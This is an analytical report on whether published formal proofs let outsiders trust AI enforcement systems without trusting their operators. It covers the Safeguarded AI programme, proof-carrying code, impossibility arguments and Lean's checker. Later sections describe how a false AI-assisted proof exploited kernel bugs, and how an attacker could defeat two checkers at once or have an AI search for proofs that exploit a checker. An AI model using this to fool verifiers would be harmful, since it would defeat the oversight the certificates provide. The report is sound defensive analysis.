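# Publicly checkable proofs and specifications as a basis for trust in AI enforcement

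## What a publicly checkable proof is, and why it was proposed for AI enforcement

Formal verification is a branch of computer science in which people prove things about computer systems the way mathematicians prove theorems. Engineers first write a formal specification, which states in mathematical language what the system must or must not do. They then construct a proof that the system meets the specification, and a separate program checks the proof line by line. Unlike testing, which samples a system's behaviour, a proof covers every case its assumptions allow, including cases nobody thought to test.

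Some AI safety researchers want to apply the method to AI enforcement, which means using AI systems to detect, prevent or penalise conduct that a rule forbids. The conduct that worries them most is the development of dangerous AI. People would have reason to fear a system with that kind of power. Its operator, the body that runs it, might be a government, a company or an alliance of states. The outsiders, meaning everyone who is affected by the system but has no control over it, might include a rival state, a firm or an ordinary citizen. They would need a reason to believe the operator's account of what the system does. The researchers propose publishing the specification and the proof, so that outsiders can run the check themselves. This report tests the claim that outsiders can know what the system will do without trusting its operator.

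### The power limiter

Companies train large AI models in data centres, buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity. Suppose a regulator licenses each data centre for a certain amount of power and installs an AI system, the power limiter, that can disconnect the site. No such system exists. Its published rule would be: the limiter may cut a licensed data centre's power only if the meter has read above the licensed limit for ten minutes, and it must restore the power within 24 hours.

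To write this in logic, let m(s) be the meter reading at time s and L the licensed limit. The sign ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is at least one", and an arrow between two statements means "if the first, then the second".

(1) ∀t: Cut(t) → (∀s from t − 10 min to t: m(s) > L)

(2) ∀t: Cut(t) → (∃u from t to t + 24 h: Restore(u))

Line (1) means that whenever the limiter cuts the power, every reading in the preceding ten minutes was above the limit. Line (2) means that power is restored within a day of every cut. Neither line requires the limiter to cut power, so a limiter that never cut power to any site would satisfy both.

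The example is simpler than anything a regulator would want, but it resembles what researchers have had in mind. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) lists among its sample applications an AI system that manages a computing centre. Its specification would include legal caps on computing, and part of the system's job would be to keep unauthorised programs off the machines.

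### From the rule to a proof

Line (1) concerns only the limiter's inputs, which are readings, and its outputs, which are commands to a switch. Line (2) also requires power to come back on, which the command alone does not guarantee. Proving line (2) therefore takes a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and of how its actions affect them. Here the model might need only the assumption that the switch closes and power returns within one hour of the command. Most of what people mean by safety is like line (2). As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, without a world model one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, and harm comes from the later effects of those outputs.

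Suppose the meter delivers one reading per second and a small program sits between the AI model and the switch. The program keeps a counter, c. It adds one to c after a reading above L and resets c to zero after any other reading. It passes on a request to cut power only when c is at least 600. It also starts a timer at each cut and sends the command to restore power 23 hours later, whatever the AI model has requested in the meantime.

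The proof of line (1) relies on the fact that, at every moment, the last c readings were all above L. Computer scientists call such a fact an invariant. It holds at the start because c is zero. If it holds before a new reading, it also holds afterwards, because a high reading extends the run of high readings and raises c by one, while any other reading resets c to zero. By induction, the invariant always holds. A cut requires c to be at least 600, so the last 600 readings, ten minutes' worth, must all have been above the limit. Line (2) follows from the timer and the world model, since 23 hours plus at most one hour is at most 24 hours.

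This argument does not depend on how the AI model works. The small program is a gatekeeper, a component that lets an AI system act only when a check shows that the action meets the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues' framework can likewise yield a guarantee even if its central AI system remains impossible to interpret.

A proof certificate is a record that lets a simple program confirm that a claim follows from stated assumptions. For the limiter, it would consist of the invariant and the few steps above, written in a formal language. The proof checker is the program that accepts or rejects the proof, and the kernel is the core part of the checker that applies the rules of logic. The checker goes through the proof mechanically, confirming that each line either is an assumption or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules.

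Finding the proof takes much more work than checking it, since somebody has to think of the invariant. Similarly, discovering that 8,051 is not a prime number takes some patience, but confirming it takes one multiplication, 83 × 97. The two factors are a certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to the difference between finding a needle in a haystack and verifying that it is a needle. They add that a checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of human-written code, so people need to understand only those lines, not the system or its proof.

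If the checker is sound, an outsider can trust a proof that passes it, even if the proof came from the operator, a hostile state, or an AI system that nobody understands.

The outsider still has to rely on the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a checked proof to mean what people take it to mean. For the limiter, this includes the checker, the two lines of logic, the assumption about the switch, and the match between the program in the proof and the program wired to the switch. It also includes the meter, because line (1) is about readings and the regulator presumably cares about power. Each of these can fail separately. The proof shortens the trusted base by removing the AI model and the people who built it, at least for this rule.

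### Where the proposal came from

This proposal grew out of a December 2022 plan by David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad and first author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he asked what kind of AI system could help to end the "acute risk period" ethically, without creating catastrophic risks worse than the ones it removed. The acute risk period is the time during which a single badly built or misused AI system could cause a global disaster.

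His architecture kept three jobs apart. One was to learn a world model from scientific data and to draw out from people what they want. Another was to plan against that model, and the last was to act in real time. The plan stood on four hypotheses:

- Humans could fully understand a world model that was also accurate enough for the purpose.
- Some set of features, intelligible to people, would make humanity's survival likely so long as all of them stayed near zero.
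- A formally verified program could set bounds on how an AI system would perform in that model, with help from other AI systems that could affect the cost of the check and never its correctness.
- A limit on the system's time horizon would keep it from locking in a particular future.

The third hypothesis already divides the work between an untrusted finder and a trusted checker. davidad thought that if any of the four hypotheses failed, the failure would be detectable before deployment, so the attempt would be unsuccessful but not catastrophic. That is easier to believe of the third hypothesis than of the first, because it is obvious when a search finds no proof, whereas a world model with something missing may look complete.

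The word "ethically" referred to the people affected. The design's "bargaining solver" would calculate how much each stakeholder would gain from each candidate policy, then select a compromise that could not be improved for one without making another worse off. The stakeholders would then review the result and decide, perhaps by weighted majority, whether to deploy it. The plan was very ambitious, and one footnote mentions an initial period in which the deployed agent would build "planetary-scale infrastructure".

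When asked why such a system needed a formal specification, davidad compared it to law. He wrote that people's informal judgements are buggy and inconsistent, and that gradually formalising bright lines around bad conduct seems to have done much to reduce such conduct. He wanted a conservative property that would rule out some of the worst outcomes and secure a minimum of good ones, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. He did not expect to write down everything that humans value.

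*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, followed in May 2024. It reduced the scheme to three parts: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier, which supplies an auditable certificate that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Each part is graded. Verifiers, for example, range from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, through various kinds of testing to level 9, a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. The authors consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because a person who understands the checker does not need to read the proof.

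The proof holds only relative to the world model, so the guarantee must be discounted for the chance that the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to do this in a simple case. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system that provably meets its specification in the model for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. It is difficult to know ε, but if the limiter's world model had a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong each day, and each day counted as one step, the guarantee for a year would be about 96 per cent.

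Dalrymple and colleagues make the political argument only briefly. They argue that regulators and outside observers can inspect and dispute a concrete specification, but not an opaque training procedure. They also argue that certificates would help several parties coordinate, since all could confirm that a system conforms to an agreed specification "in a way that requires minimal trust among said parties", and they cite nuclear treaties as a precedent. They do not claim that certificates would remove the need for trust entirely.

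### ARIA's gatekeeper and its sample formula

By then the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of high-risk research, had hired Dalrymple to direct a programme on the idea. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, criticises the current practice of putting a finite set of questions to a model and releasing it if few enough of the answers are unsafe. Such a test can reveal a problem, but passing it gives little confidence about how the model would answer other questions. Dalrymple wanted a bound that holds across an infinite family of plausible starting conditions, and proposed the following workflow to get it.

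1. Groups of people deliberate about risks and benefits, and an AI model turns their discussion into proposed changes to a quantitative specification. Other AI models propose changes to the world model, drawing on conversations with experts, on scientific papers and on data. These drafting models have roughly human-level ability.
2. Humans audit every proposed change, much as programmers review each other's code, and a version-control system keeps the record.
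3. Developers train a further AI system, potentially far more capable than any person, so that its behaviour becomes easier to verify. Alongside the training, a proof search looks for a certificate.
4. A proof checker, itself formally verified, examines the certificate. The certificate must establish that, for every starting condition in the family, the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most some agreed percentage.
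5. If the check succeeds, the operator deploys the system that the proof is about.

Dalrymple also wanted monitors to run after deployment and compare incoming data with the world model, in case reality departed from it.

The thesis includes a sample specification. In slightly simplified notation it is:

P over ω [ ∃v: Harmed(v, World(AIController, ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v, World(DoNothing, ω)) ] < 10⁻⁴

Here ω stands for one way all the unknowns, such as the weather, equipment faults and other people's actions, might turn out. For each ω, one runs the world model twice, first with the AI system in control and then with a controller that does nothing. The sign ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The expression in square brackets is therefore true if at least one person v is harmed in the first run but not in the second. The specification requires the probability of this to be below one in 10,000.

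The comparison is counterfactual, so harm that would have happened anyway does not count against the AI system, and neither does harm that the system fails to prevent. Rescuing some people does not offset hurting others. A controller that does nothing passes automatically, because the two runs are then identical. The workflow therefore needs separate criteria for success at the task. The figure of 10⁻⁴ applies to one run of the model, which could cover anything from an afternoon to a decade.

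The formula is awkward for enforcement because an enforcer does harm on purpose. When the power limiter disconnects a site that has broken its licence, the owner loses money he would have kept if the limiter had done nothing. If "Harmed" includes that loss, every rightful disconnection counts as a violation and the specification forbids nearly all enforcement. If it excludes the loss, somebody has decided whose losses matter, and readers can easily overlook that decision because it is inside a definition.

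The thesis discusses outsiders most explicitly in a passage on intellectual property. Dalrymple explained that the modelling language and the checker would be open source, partly because they were ultimately meant as the platform for a "global assurance mechanism". Different actors would use it to verify certificates from each other's AI systems and so confirm compliance with internationally agreed norms. Dalrymple hoped that rivals would cooperate on these terms, and presented a simple game-theoretic model alongside that hope. The machine-learning research was to take place in a secure facility under strict confidentiality agreements, because the results could also help people to misuse AI, so outsiders would have had the checker but not the systems.

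A footnote suggests that entities that distrust each other might verify compliance through zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that show a statement is true without revealing anything else. One state could then show another that a secret AI model meets an agreed specification without handing the model over. Dalrymple described the computation required as substantial but declining.

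In a later version of the thesis, Dalrymple loosened his definition of a certificate. He was unsure whether AI systems would find proofs of the strong kind, so he also allowed records of a randomised calculation. An outsider checks such a record by confirming that the random numbers came from a verifiable source and that the steps are valid. The result may be only an estimate that would become correct if the calculation ran long enough, which is a much weaker guarantee than a proven bound.

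### ARIA's change of course

The global version of the plan did not last. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that general-purpose models would soon acquire by default many of the skills the programme had planned to pay a dedicated team to develop. ARIA therefore dropped the machine-learning strand. It later also redirected the applications work towards cybersecurity. ARIA explains in its online description of the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, that events had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both good and harmful uses might stay out of open circulation. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

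Ammann's second *Safeguarded AI* thesis made the new direction official in May 2026. She wrote that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely" and that the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. The £18 million originally meant for machine learning went to tools for modelling and proof, and cybersecurity became the first field of application. ARIA has since committed £22 million of a total £59 million budget to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure.

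These reasons concern the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics. Neither undermines the logic of certificates, and faster AI progress somewhat strengthens it, because finding proofs is the laborious part of the method and better AI makes it easier. But the retreat does matter for enforcement, because states must want a mechanism for checking each other's AI systems, and the programme that set out to build that consensus now thinks it unlikely to come in time.

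The problem of the outsider remains in the new thesis on a smaller scale, for example when a regulator has to decide whether to accept a vendor's safety case. As AI systems take over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. She also observes that a proof is useful only to the extent that parties are willing to act on it, and that a party who did not produce the proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question.

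## Theoretical arguments: what a checked proof does and does not establish

In the 1990s, computer scientists solved the outsider's problem for one case, where someone is about to run a program from a stranger on their own machine. Their solution is the basis for the strongest form of the claim that a proof can replace trust.

### Proof-carrying code

Programs run faster inside an operating system's core, but the core controls the whole machine, so a bad program there can do a lot of damage. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes an operating system that publishes a safety policy and admits any program that comes with a proof of compliance. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) sets out the general method and calls the party that runs the program the consumer and the party that supplies it the producer.

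1. The consumer publishes a safety policy, which lists the permitted operations and their conditions. It also states what the program may assume when it starts and what it must guarantee when it finishes.
2. The producer writes the program and marks it with invariants.
3. The producer runs a fixed procedure that goes through the program instruction by instruction and yields one logical formula, the verification condition. If the formula is provable, the program obeys the policy. The producer finds a proof and sends it along with the program.
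4. The consumer runs the same procedure on the program that arrived, obtains the verification condition afresh, and checks that the attached proof proves that formula.
5. If it does, the consumer runs the program as often as they like, without further checks.

In step 4, the consumer works out what needs proving from the code that is about to run, rather than relying on the producer to say. For line (1) of the power limiter's rule, the verification condition would require the invariant to still hold after every new reading. For cuts, it would also require that if the last c readings were above L and c is at least 600, then the last 600 readings were above L.

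Suppose somebody changes the program's threshold from 600 to 60 on the way to the consumer. The part about cuts now starts from "c is at least 60" and still ends with 600 high readings. That is false, so no valid proof of it exists. If somebody changes the threshold to 900 instead, the part about cuts is still true, but the old proof may not fit it. If the proof doesn't fit, the consumer rejects the program. If it does, the altered program still obeys line (1). Necula therefore wrote that tampering is "either detected or harmless with respect to the safety policy". Tampering can still do harm that the policy doesn't cover. A limiter that waits fifteen minutes lets a site overdraw for longer, which line (1) allows.

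The consumer does not need a signature or an opinion of the producer. Necula pointed out that a signature shows only who wrote the code, and that trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously. The consumer does have to trust the checking procedure and the soundness of the policy. A simple version of the proof checker takes a couple of pages of code. Necula's hand-written filters for network traffic ran ten times as fast as equivalent filters under a standard interpreter, because they needed no checks at run time.

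Necula's consumer writes the policy and owns the machine. In AI enforcement, an outsider usually does neither, because the rule comes from a regulator or a treaty and the limiter runs in a building he cannot enter. He can carry out step 4 on a published program and learn that it obeys the published rule, but step 5 happens inside that building.

Even for the consumer, the guarantee has conditions. Necula proved his method sound for an abstract machine, a mathematical description of a particular processor. On that machine, an accepted program reads only permitted memory and, if it finishes, finishes in a permitted state. His worked example ignores sums too large for the machine to store. Yet in his conclusion he describes the consumer as "absolutely certain" that the code respects the policy. Critics had been attacking such language for nearly twenty years.

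### Whether anyone has to read the proof

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that verification rests on a mistake about why people believe theorems. A mathematician explains a new proof to colleagues and, if they find it interesting, writes it up. Referees read it, and other people restate it, generalise it and use it in their own work. Other mathematicians find errors along the way. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. An American and a Japanese group produced apparent proofs of contradictory results in topology and exchanged them, but neither could find the other's mistake.

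Program verifications, they argued, get none of this attention because they are long, shallow and extremely dull. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and returns to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". He would know that the program was formally correct, but not how reliable or safe it was, or what would happen outside its limits. Nobody would ever read the proof, so his belief in it would be blind faith. This is a problem for a scheme that relies on publishing proofs to earn trust.

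The computer scientist Leslie Lamport answered at the time in a *Letter to the Editor*. He later wrote that the paper made some excellent observations but offered a false choice between ignoring verification and believing in a version of it that only its most naive supporters held. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) gave a fuller reply thirty years later. Computers are good at checking very long chains of very small steps. People already rely on compilers, which translate programs into machine code, without reading the output. By 2009 mathematicians had machine-checked proofs of 30,000 to 75,000 lines, including one of the four-colour theorem, which Kempe had failed to prove. Some theorems with short statements have no short proof, so insisting on readable proofs means giving those theorems up. De Millo and colleagues had also predicted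 that the machine would never print "VERIFIED" for a real program, but verified compilers and operating-system components have since proved them wrong.

The reply succeeds for the proof itself, since an outsider who has good reason to trust the checker does not need to read 20,000 lines. But people still have to examine the checker and the specification. A popular checker gets plenty of scrutiny because many people use it for unrelated work, while only people who care about the limiter will read its specification. De Millo and colleagues had noticed this difficulty too, pointing out that a requirement starts out informal, so the step from it to a formal text must also be informal. Asperti and colleagues answered with a distinction that W. D. Maurer had drawn in 1979, between showing that a program meets its specification and showing that the specification meets its users' expectations. Maurer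 thought that neither was worth much without the other and that the second could only be informal, which concedes De Millo and colleagues' point.

A less famous objection in the 1979 paper applies directly to enforcement. De Millo and colleagues held that a proof has value only if people derived the program and the specification independently. In practice, developers adjust each with the other in mind. Suppose an operator writes both, and the limiter sometimes takes 30 hours to restore power. The easiest way to get a valid proof is to change "24 h" to "48 h" in line (2). The new proof will pass every check, and only someone who compares successive versions of the specification will notice the change.

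### Theorems about models

James Fetzer's *Program verification* (1988) made a more philosophical objection. An algorithm is a logical structure, so one can prove things about it. A program running on a computer is a physical process, which we can know about only from experience, so no proof can guarantee how it will perform. In the limiter example, no theorem can rule out that the switch has rusted open. Fetzer concluded that the success of verification as a completely reliable method was "not even a theoretical possibility".

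Fetzer's article caused a furore. In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven colleagues called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, arguing that the technical literature carefully described the limits of verification. Fetzer replied in the same pages that his target was real, meaning the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written that one can in principle deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. Hoare's claim was conditional, because it included the words "in any given environment", which at least one account of the dispute left out. Fetzer accepted a "relative" kind of verification that applies to physical systems but is never conclusive. He said he was objecting to the false belief that a proof guarantees performance, which his opponents also seem to have rejected.

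In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise described a "Fallacy of Identification", in which people confuse a mathematical model with the thing it models. Every theorem about a computer is a theorem about a model of the computer, and it applies to the machine only as far as the model fits. The evidence for the fit usually comes from experience. The same is true of all applied mathematics, though Barwise thought that models of computers were better than most.

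Barwise was less optimistic about whole systems. Proving that a computer system does its job in the world, and not just that a program carries out its algorithm, also requires modelling the system's surroundings and the people in them. He wrote that modelling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling users' beliefs and desires. This is a problem for enforcement, which depends mostly on those surroundings. The limiter's counter is easy to model, but it is hard to model a data centre owner who wants to defeat the limiter.

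*The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) argues that Fetzer's objection works only against people who would stop testing once they had a proof. The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system core, still test the code that their proof assumes is correct, the configurations it does not cover, the timing, and the way seL4 works with other software. They also test verified code to confirm that its interface is what they intended. Paulson adds that testing cannot replace proof. An experienced driver can judge a car from a short drive, but a computer system may work well in a trial and still fail catastrophically under one very specific, seemingly harmless condition.

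### Adding up the ways to be wrong

A checked proof therefore establishes a conditional. If the checker is right, the running system is the one in the proof, and the world behaves as the world model describes, then the system meets its formal specification, or breaks it with no more than some stated probability. It can let people down in four places:

- **The checker errs.** It accepts an invalid proof because of a soundness bug, or because of a fault in the software or hardware underneath it. Nobody can remove this item by proof alone. Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent logic strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so some trust in the logic has to come from outside it.
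- **The running system differs.** The operator publishes one program and installs another, or somebody alters the program later.
- **The world lies outside the model.** The meter drifts, the switch sticks, or the site draws power from a generator that the meter does not measure.
- **The specification is misread or unfair.** The system does exactly what the formula requires, but people understood the formula differently, or it treats some of them unjustly.

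The following numbers are invented. Suppose a proof shows that the limiter will break its specification during a year with probability at most 0.0001. Suppose also that the chance of a checker error is 0.001, the chance that the running system is not the proven one is 0.01, and the chance that the world model is wrong in some way that matters is 0.02. Then

P(violation) ≤ 0.0001 + 0.001 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.0311.

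If nothing has gone wrong with the checker, the system or the model, the proven bound applies. Otherwise, at least one of them has failed, and the chance of that is at most the sum of their separate chances of failure, whether or not the failures are independent. If they were independent, the figure would be 0.0309, and if they tended to occur together it would be lower.

The bound is 0.0311, or about 3 per cent, and the proven figure contributes a third of one per cent of it. A proof a hundred times stronger would lower the bound only to 0.0310, while halving the chance of a wrong world model would lower it to 0.0211. An operator should therefore probably pay for engineers to take measurements rather than for a stronger proof.

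The sum overstates the risk in one respect, because it counts every failure as though it led to a violation. It greatly understates the risk, however, when somebody wants the system to fail. A figure of 0.001 for checker errors might suit proofs that engineers wrote in good faith. But if an operator has an AI system search through millions of candidate proofs of a false statement, only those that exploit a bug can pass. Likewise, a deliberate swap of the program is more likely than an accidental one when the operator has a motive, and the owner of a site can tamper with the meter. The inequality still holds with these higher probabilities, but we can no longer estimate them from past failure rates.

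Outsiders must also estimate the probabilities themselves. A rival state that puts the chance of a swapped program at 0.3 gets a bound of about 0.32, and a better proof will not reassure it.

The sum bounds the probability that the limiter breaks its specification. An unfair specification does not make that more likely, so it does not belong in the sum. Suppose large companies have negotiated generous limits, while small ones have limits they exceed every week in normal operation. The limiter could follow its specification perfectly and still act unjustly with every cut. Reducing the other terms would only make it enforce the unfair limits more reliably. Unfairness also has no frequency to estimate, since people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about what is fair.

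Misreading is different, because there is a fact about what readers took the formula to mean. One could estimate the chance that they were wrong and add it to the total. The total would then bound the probability of a different event, namely that the limiter does something people thought they had ruled out.

### Rice's theorem

Some critics go further and argue that mathematics forbids such proofs for advanced AI. They usually start from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if a property concerns what programs do, rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has that property.

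*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives a short argument that also applies to the limiter. For any program Q, one can write a new program that runs Q and, if Q ever finishes, immediately cuts the power whatever the meter reads. Assuming the meter has been reading low, the new program breaks line (1) if and only if Q finishes. An algorithm that could decide for every program whether it obeys line (1) could therefore decide for every program whether it ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

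Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent machine. The usual reply is that the theorem concerns a procedure for arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to verify particular programs, which they can write to make verification easy. In its response to the paper, CSER observes that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure settles every mathematical statement.

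Proof-carrying code makes the reply more precise. The consumer only has to check whether the text attached to a program is a valid proof of its safety, which an algorithm can always do, and never has to decide whether the program itself is safe. The consumer refuses any program without a valid proof, including some safe programs for which nobody has found a proof or none exists. Necula notes that a producer who cannot find a proof may add a check to the program that makes one easy to find. The limiter's gatekeeper is a check of this kind.

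This works because the gatekeeper can compute everything in line (1) at the moment of the request. To enforce a rule against helping anyone develop dangerous AI, the gatekeeper would have to prove things about distant consequences, and if it blocked every action for which it had no proof, it might block nearly all of them. How much a cautious gatekeeper would block depends on the rule, the model and the ability of whoever is looking for proofs, and Rice's theorem does not settle it.

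### Two recent impossibility papers

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) concludes that an AI system cannot be both truly general and certifiably safe. This conclusion depends heavily on the paper's definitions. A "general" system, for example, is one that can run any program and rewrite itself without restriction.

His first impossibility result is Rice's theorem, which applies because his "universal alignment verifier" must give the right answer for every possible program. He considers the objection that real hardware is finite and grants that exhaustive search can decide the safety of any single, fixed, finite system, though it may take impossibly long. No algorithm can decide whether a property holds across all possible finite configurations, but a regulator certifying one limiter does not need to know that.

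The paper's results on self-modification matter more, because operators will update their systems and some systems may update themselves. Gumbau Mezquita represents an update as a function that turns each program into its successor, and assumes that it turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. He proves that no algorithm can then decide, for every program, whether the update leaves its safety status unchanged. He infers that no algorithm can determine whether a program's successor will be safe, even when the current program is known to be safe.

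That inference fails, as his own example shows. The property in the example is "gives an answer on every input", and the update produces a program that gives an answer on input 0 at most. Anyone who knows that the current program has the property therefore knows that its successor will lack it. The weaker claim that holds is that for some kinds of update, no algorithm can foresee the result even when the current program is known to be safe. But a developer can avoid those kinds. If the system installs a successor only when a sound checker has accepted a proof of its safety, and otherwise stays as it is, then no update turns a safe program into an unsafe one, and the theorem's assumption does not hold. The drawback is that the system forgoes good updates that it cannot prove safe. The paper acknowledges a similar drawback in its discussion of proof-carrying code, but maintains that the logical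 obstacle remains.

Another of its theorems states that a changing system can fool any "bounded verification scheme" for ever. Such a scheme, by definition, judges a program only by its behaviour on a finite set of inputs, as testing does. A proof checker works on the program's text, and the induction about the limiter's counter covers every possible sequence of readings in a few lines, so the theorem, if anything, supports using proofs.

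*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. The paper defines a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and as trusted if people assume it is safe. It defines an AGI as a system that has some chance of solving every problem instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

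The proof defines a program G that asks an AI system A whether G always finishes. If A answers yes, G runs for ever, and otherwise G finishes. If A is safe, it cannot answer yes, because G would then run for ever and the answer would be false. So G finishes. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can prove this, but A can never give that answer. People can therefore solve a problem that A cannot, so A is not an AGI.

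The result is correct, and it still holds under somewhat looser definitions. It applies to systems that state probabilities and need only be right to within 0.25. Another version covers problems with a time limit, where a short proof exists but the system needs nearly all the allotted time to find the answer. But under the original definitions, a single such puzzle disqualifies a system from being an AGI. Panigrahy and Sharan say that the system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems and that looser definitions may be adequate in practice. Their definition of safety also permits a system to decline, as a gatekeeper does when it lacks a proof.

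The theorem limits what an AI enforcement system can certify, but it gives no reason to doubt the certificates that a sound checker accepts. Difficulties arise when a system has to judge something that contains or consults a copy of itself. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, somewhat speculatively, that such cases may be plausible once systems are general enough. Two rival states whose enforcement systems inspect each other might be among the first to encounter one.

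## Bug reports and audits: whether proof checkers can be trusted

Publishing a proof helps outsiders only if the proof checker is correct. In the summer of 2026, people found several ways to make Lean's checker, one of the most widely used, accept false proofs. Leonardo de Moura created Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that both mathematicians and software engineers use. Its developers work in public, so the record of what went wrong and how they fixed it is unusually full.

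### How a small kernel confines trust

People usually write a Lean proof as a sketch, partly in commands called tactics, which are programs that search for missing steps. A component called the elaborator turns the sketch into a proof term, which states every step explicitly, and the kernel checks that term. Tactics can contain mistakes without endangering the result, because a bad step should produce a term that the kernel rejects. The main danger is a soundness bug in the kernel itself, and a small kernel has less code that could contain one.

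An outsider can also export the proof term to a file and run an independently written checker on it. The main external checker for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, whereas the official kernel is in C++. The two programs are unlikely to contain the same mistake.

Lean's official guidance, *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the reader or exploit bugs. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For these it recommends a tool called comparator, which takes a statement the reader trusts, confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement using only permitted axioms, and checks an exported copy of the proof with a kernel. An outsider who receives a proof from the power limiter's operator should take these precautions even if he likes the operator, because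 an AI system probably wrote the proof.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture holds that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly apply one rule, which is to halve the number if it is even, and triple it and add one if it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar's proof had no gaps, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

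Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the disproof to a kernel bug and reduced it to a short proof of False, the statement that is never true. Any statement can be proved from False, so someone could have used the same bug to "prove" that the power limiter obeys its rule. The Lean team posted a fix one hour after his report and released a repaired version the same day (de Moura 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

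The bug concerned inductive types, which are definitions that list the ways of building an object. A tree, for instance, might be a node together with a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested, because trees occur inside another type, the list. To check a nested definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type to replace the list of trees and checks that instead. But some types have "phantom" parameters, which none of their components use, and these disappeared in the replacement, so the kernel never checked them. An attacker could write a nonsensical expression as a phantom parameter and derive False from it.

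Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the expression. The attack bypassed the front end with a metaprogram, a program that runs while Lean processes a proof and can send definitions straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprograms. De Moura thought this misguided, because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions on its own.

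Nanoda checked the position that the official kernel skipped, but the old version had an unrelated bug in how it handled projections, which are expressions that take one component out of a structure, such as the first half of a pair. It did not verify the name of the type that the projection referred to. The disproof filled the skipped position with an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

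Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developers had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, because the attack needed a different bug in each of two programs, but that users need current versions of both. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) gives the same advice to anyone who might receive malicious proofs.

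His conclusion is reasonable, but using two checkers gives less protection than it may seem to. If each checker had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of wrongly accepting a given proof, both would accept it one time in a million. But an attacker can deliberately put an exploit for each checker into the same proof. He only needs both checkers to have a usable bug at the same time, which is more likely when users delay their updates.

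The checkers may also share mistakes. A third checker, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had ported that part of the code from the kernel. An outsider would have learned very little from seeing those two agree.

People noticed the bug partly because a disproof of a famous conjecture is surprising and attracts experts within hours. A false proof that the limiter obeys line (1) would attract less scrutiny because it would look like the true proof everyone expected, and an operator who had found such a bug would have a strong reason not to report it.

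### Paulson's objection

Lawrence Paulson, who helped create the rival proof assistant Isabelle, drew a different lesson, arguing in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that stored proofs are a needless burden. In his tradition, the programming language prevents code outside the kernel from creating a theorem, so nobody needs to keep the proof afterwards. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared stored proofs to a spare car that you tow everywhere in case of a breakdown, and in July that backup failed too.

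Paulson also thinks Lean's kernel contains too much. In set theory and simple type theory, users derive inductive types and recursive functions from a few principles. The derivations are laborious, but they lie outside the kernel, so they cannot introduce contradictions. Lean builds inductive types into the kernel, which is where the Collatz bug was. He admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

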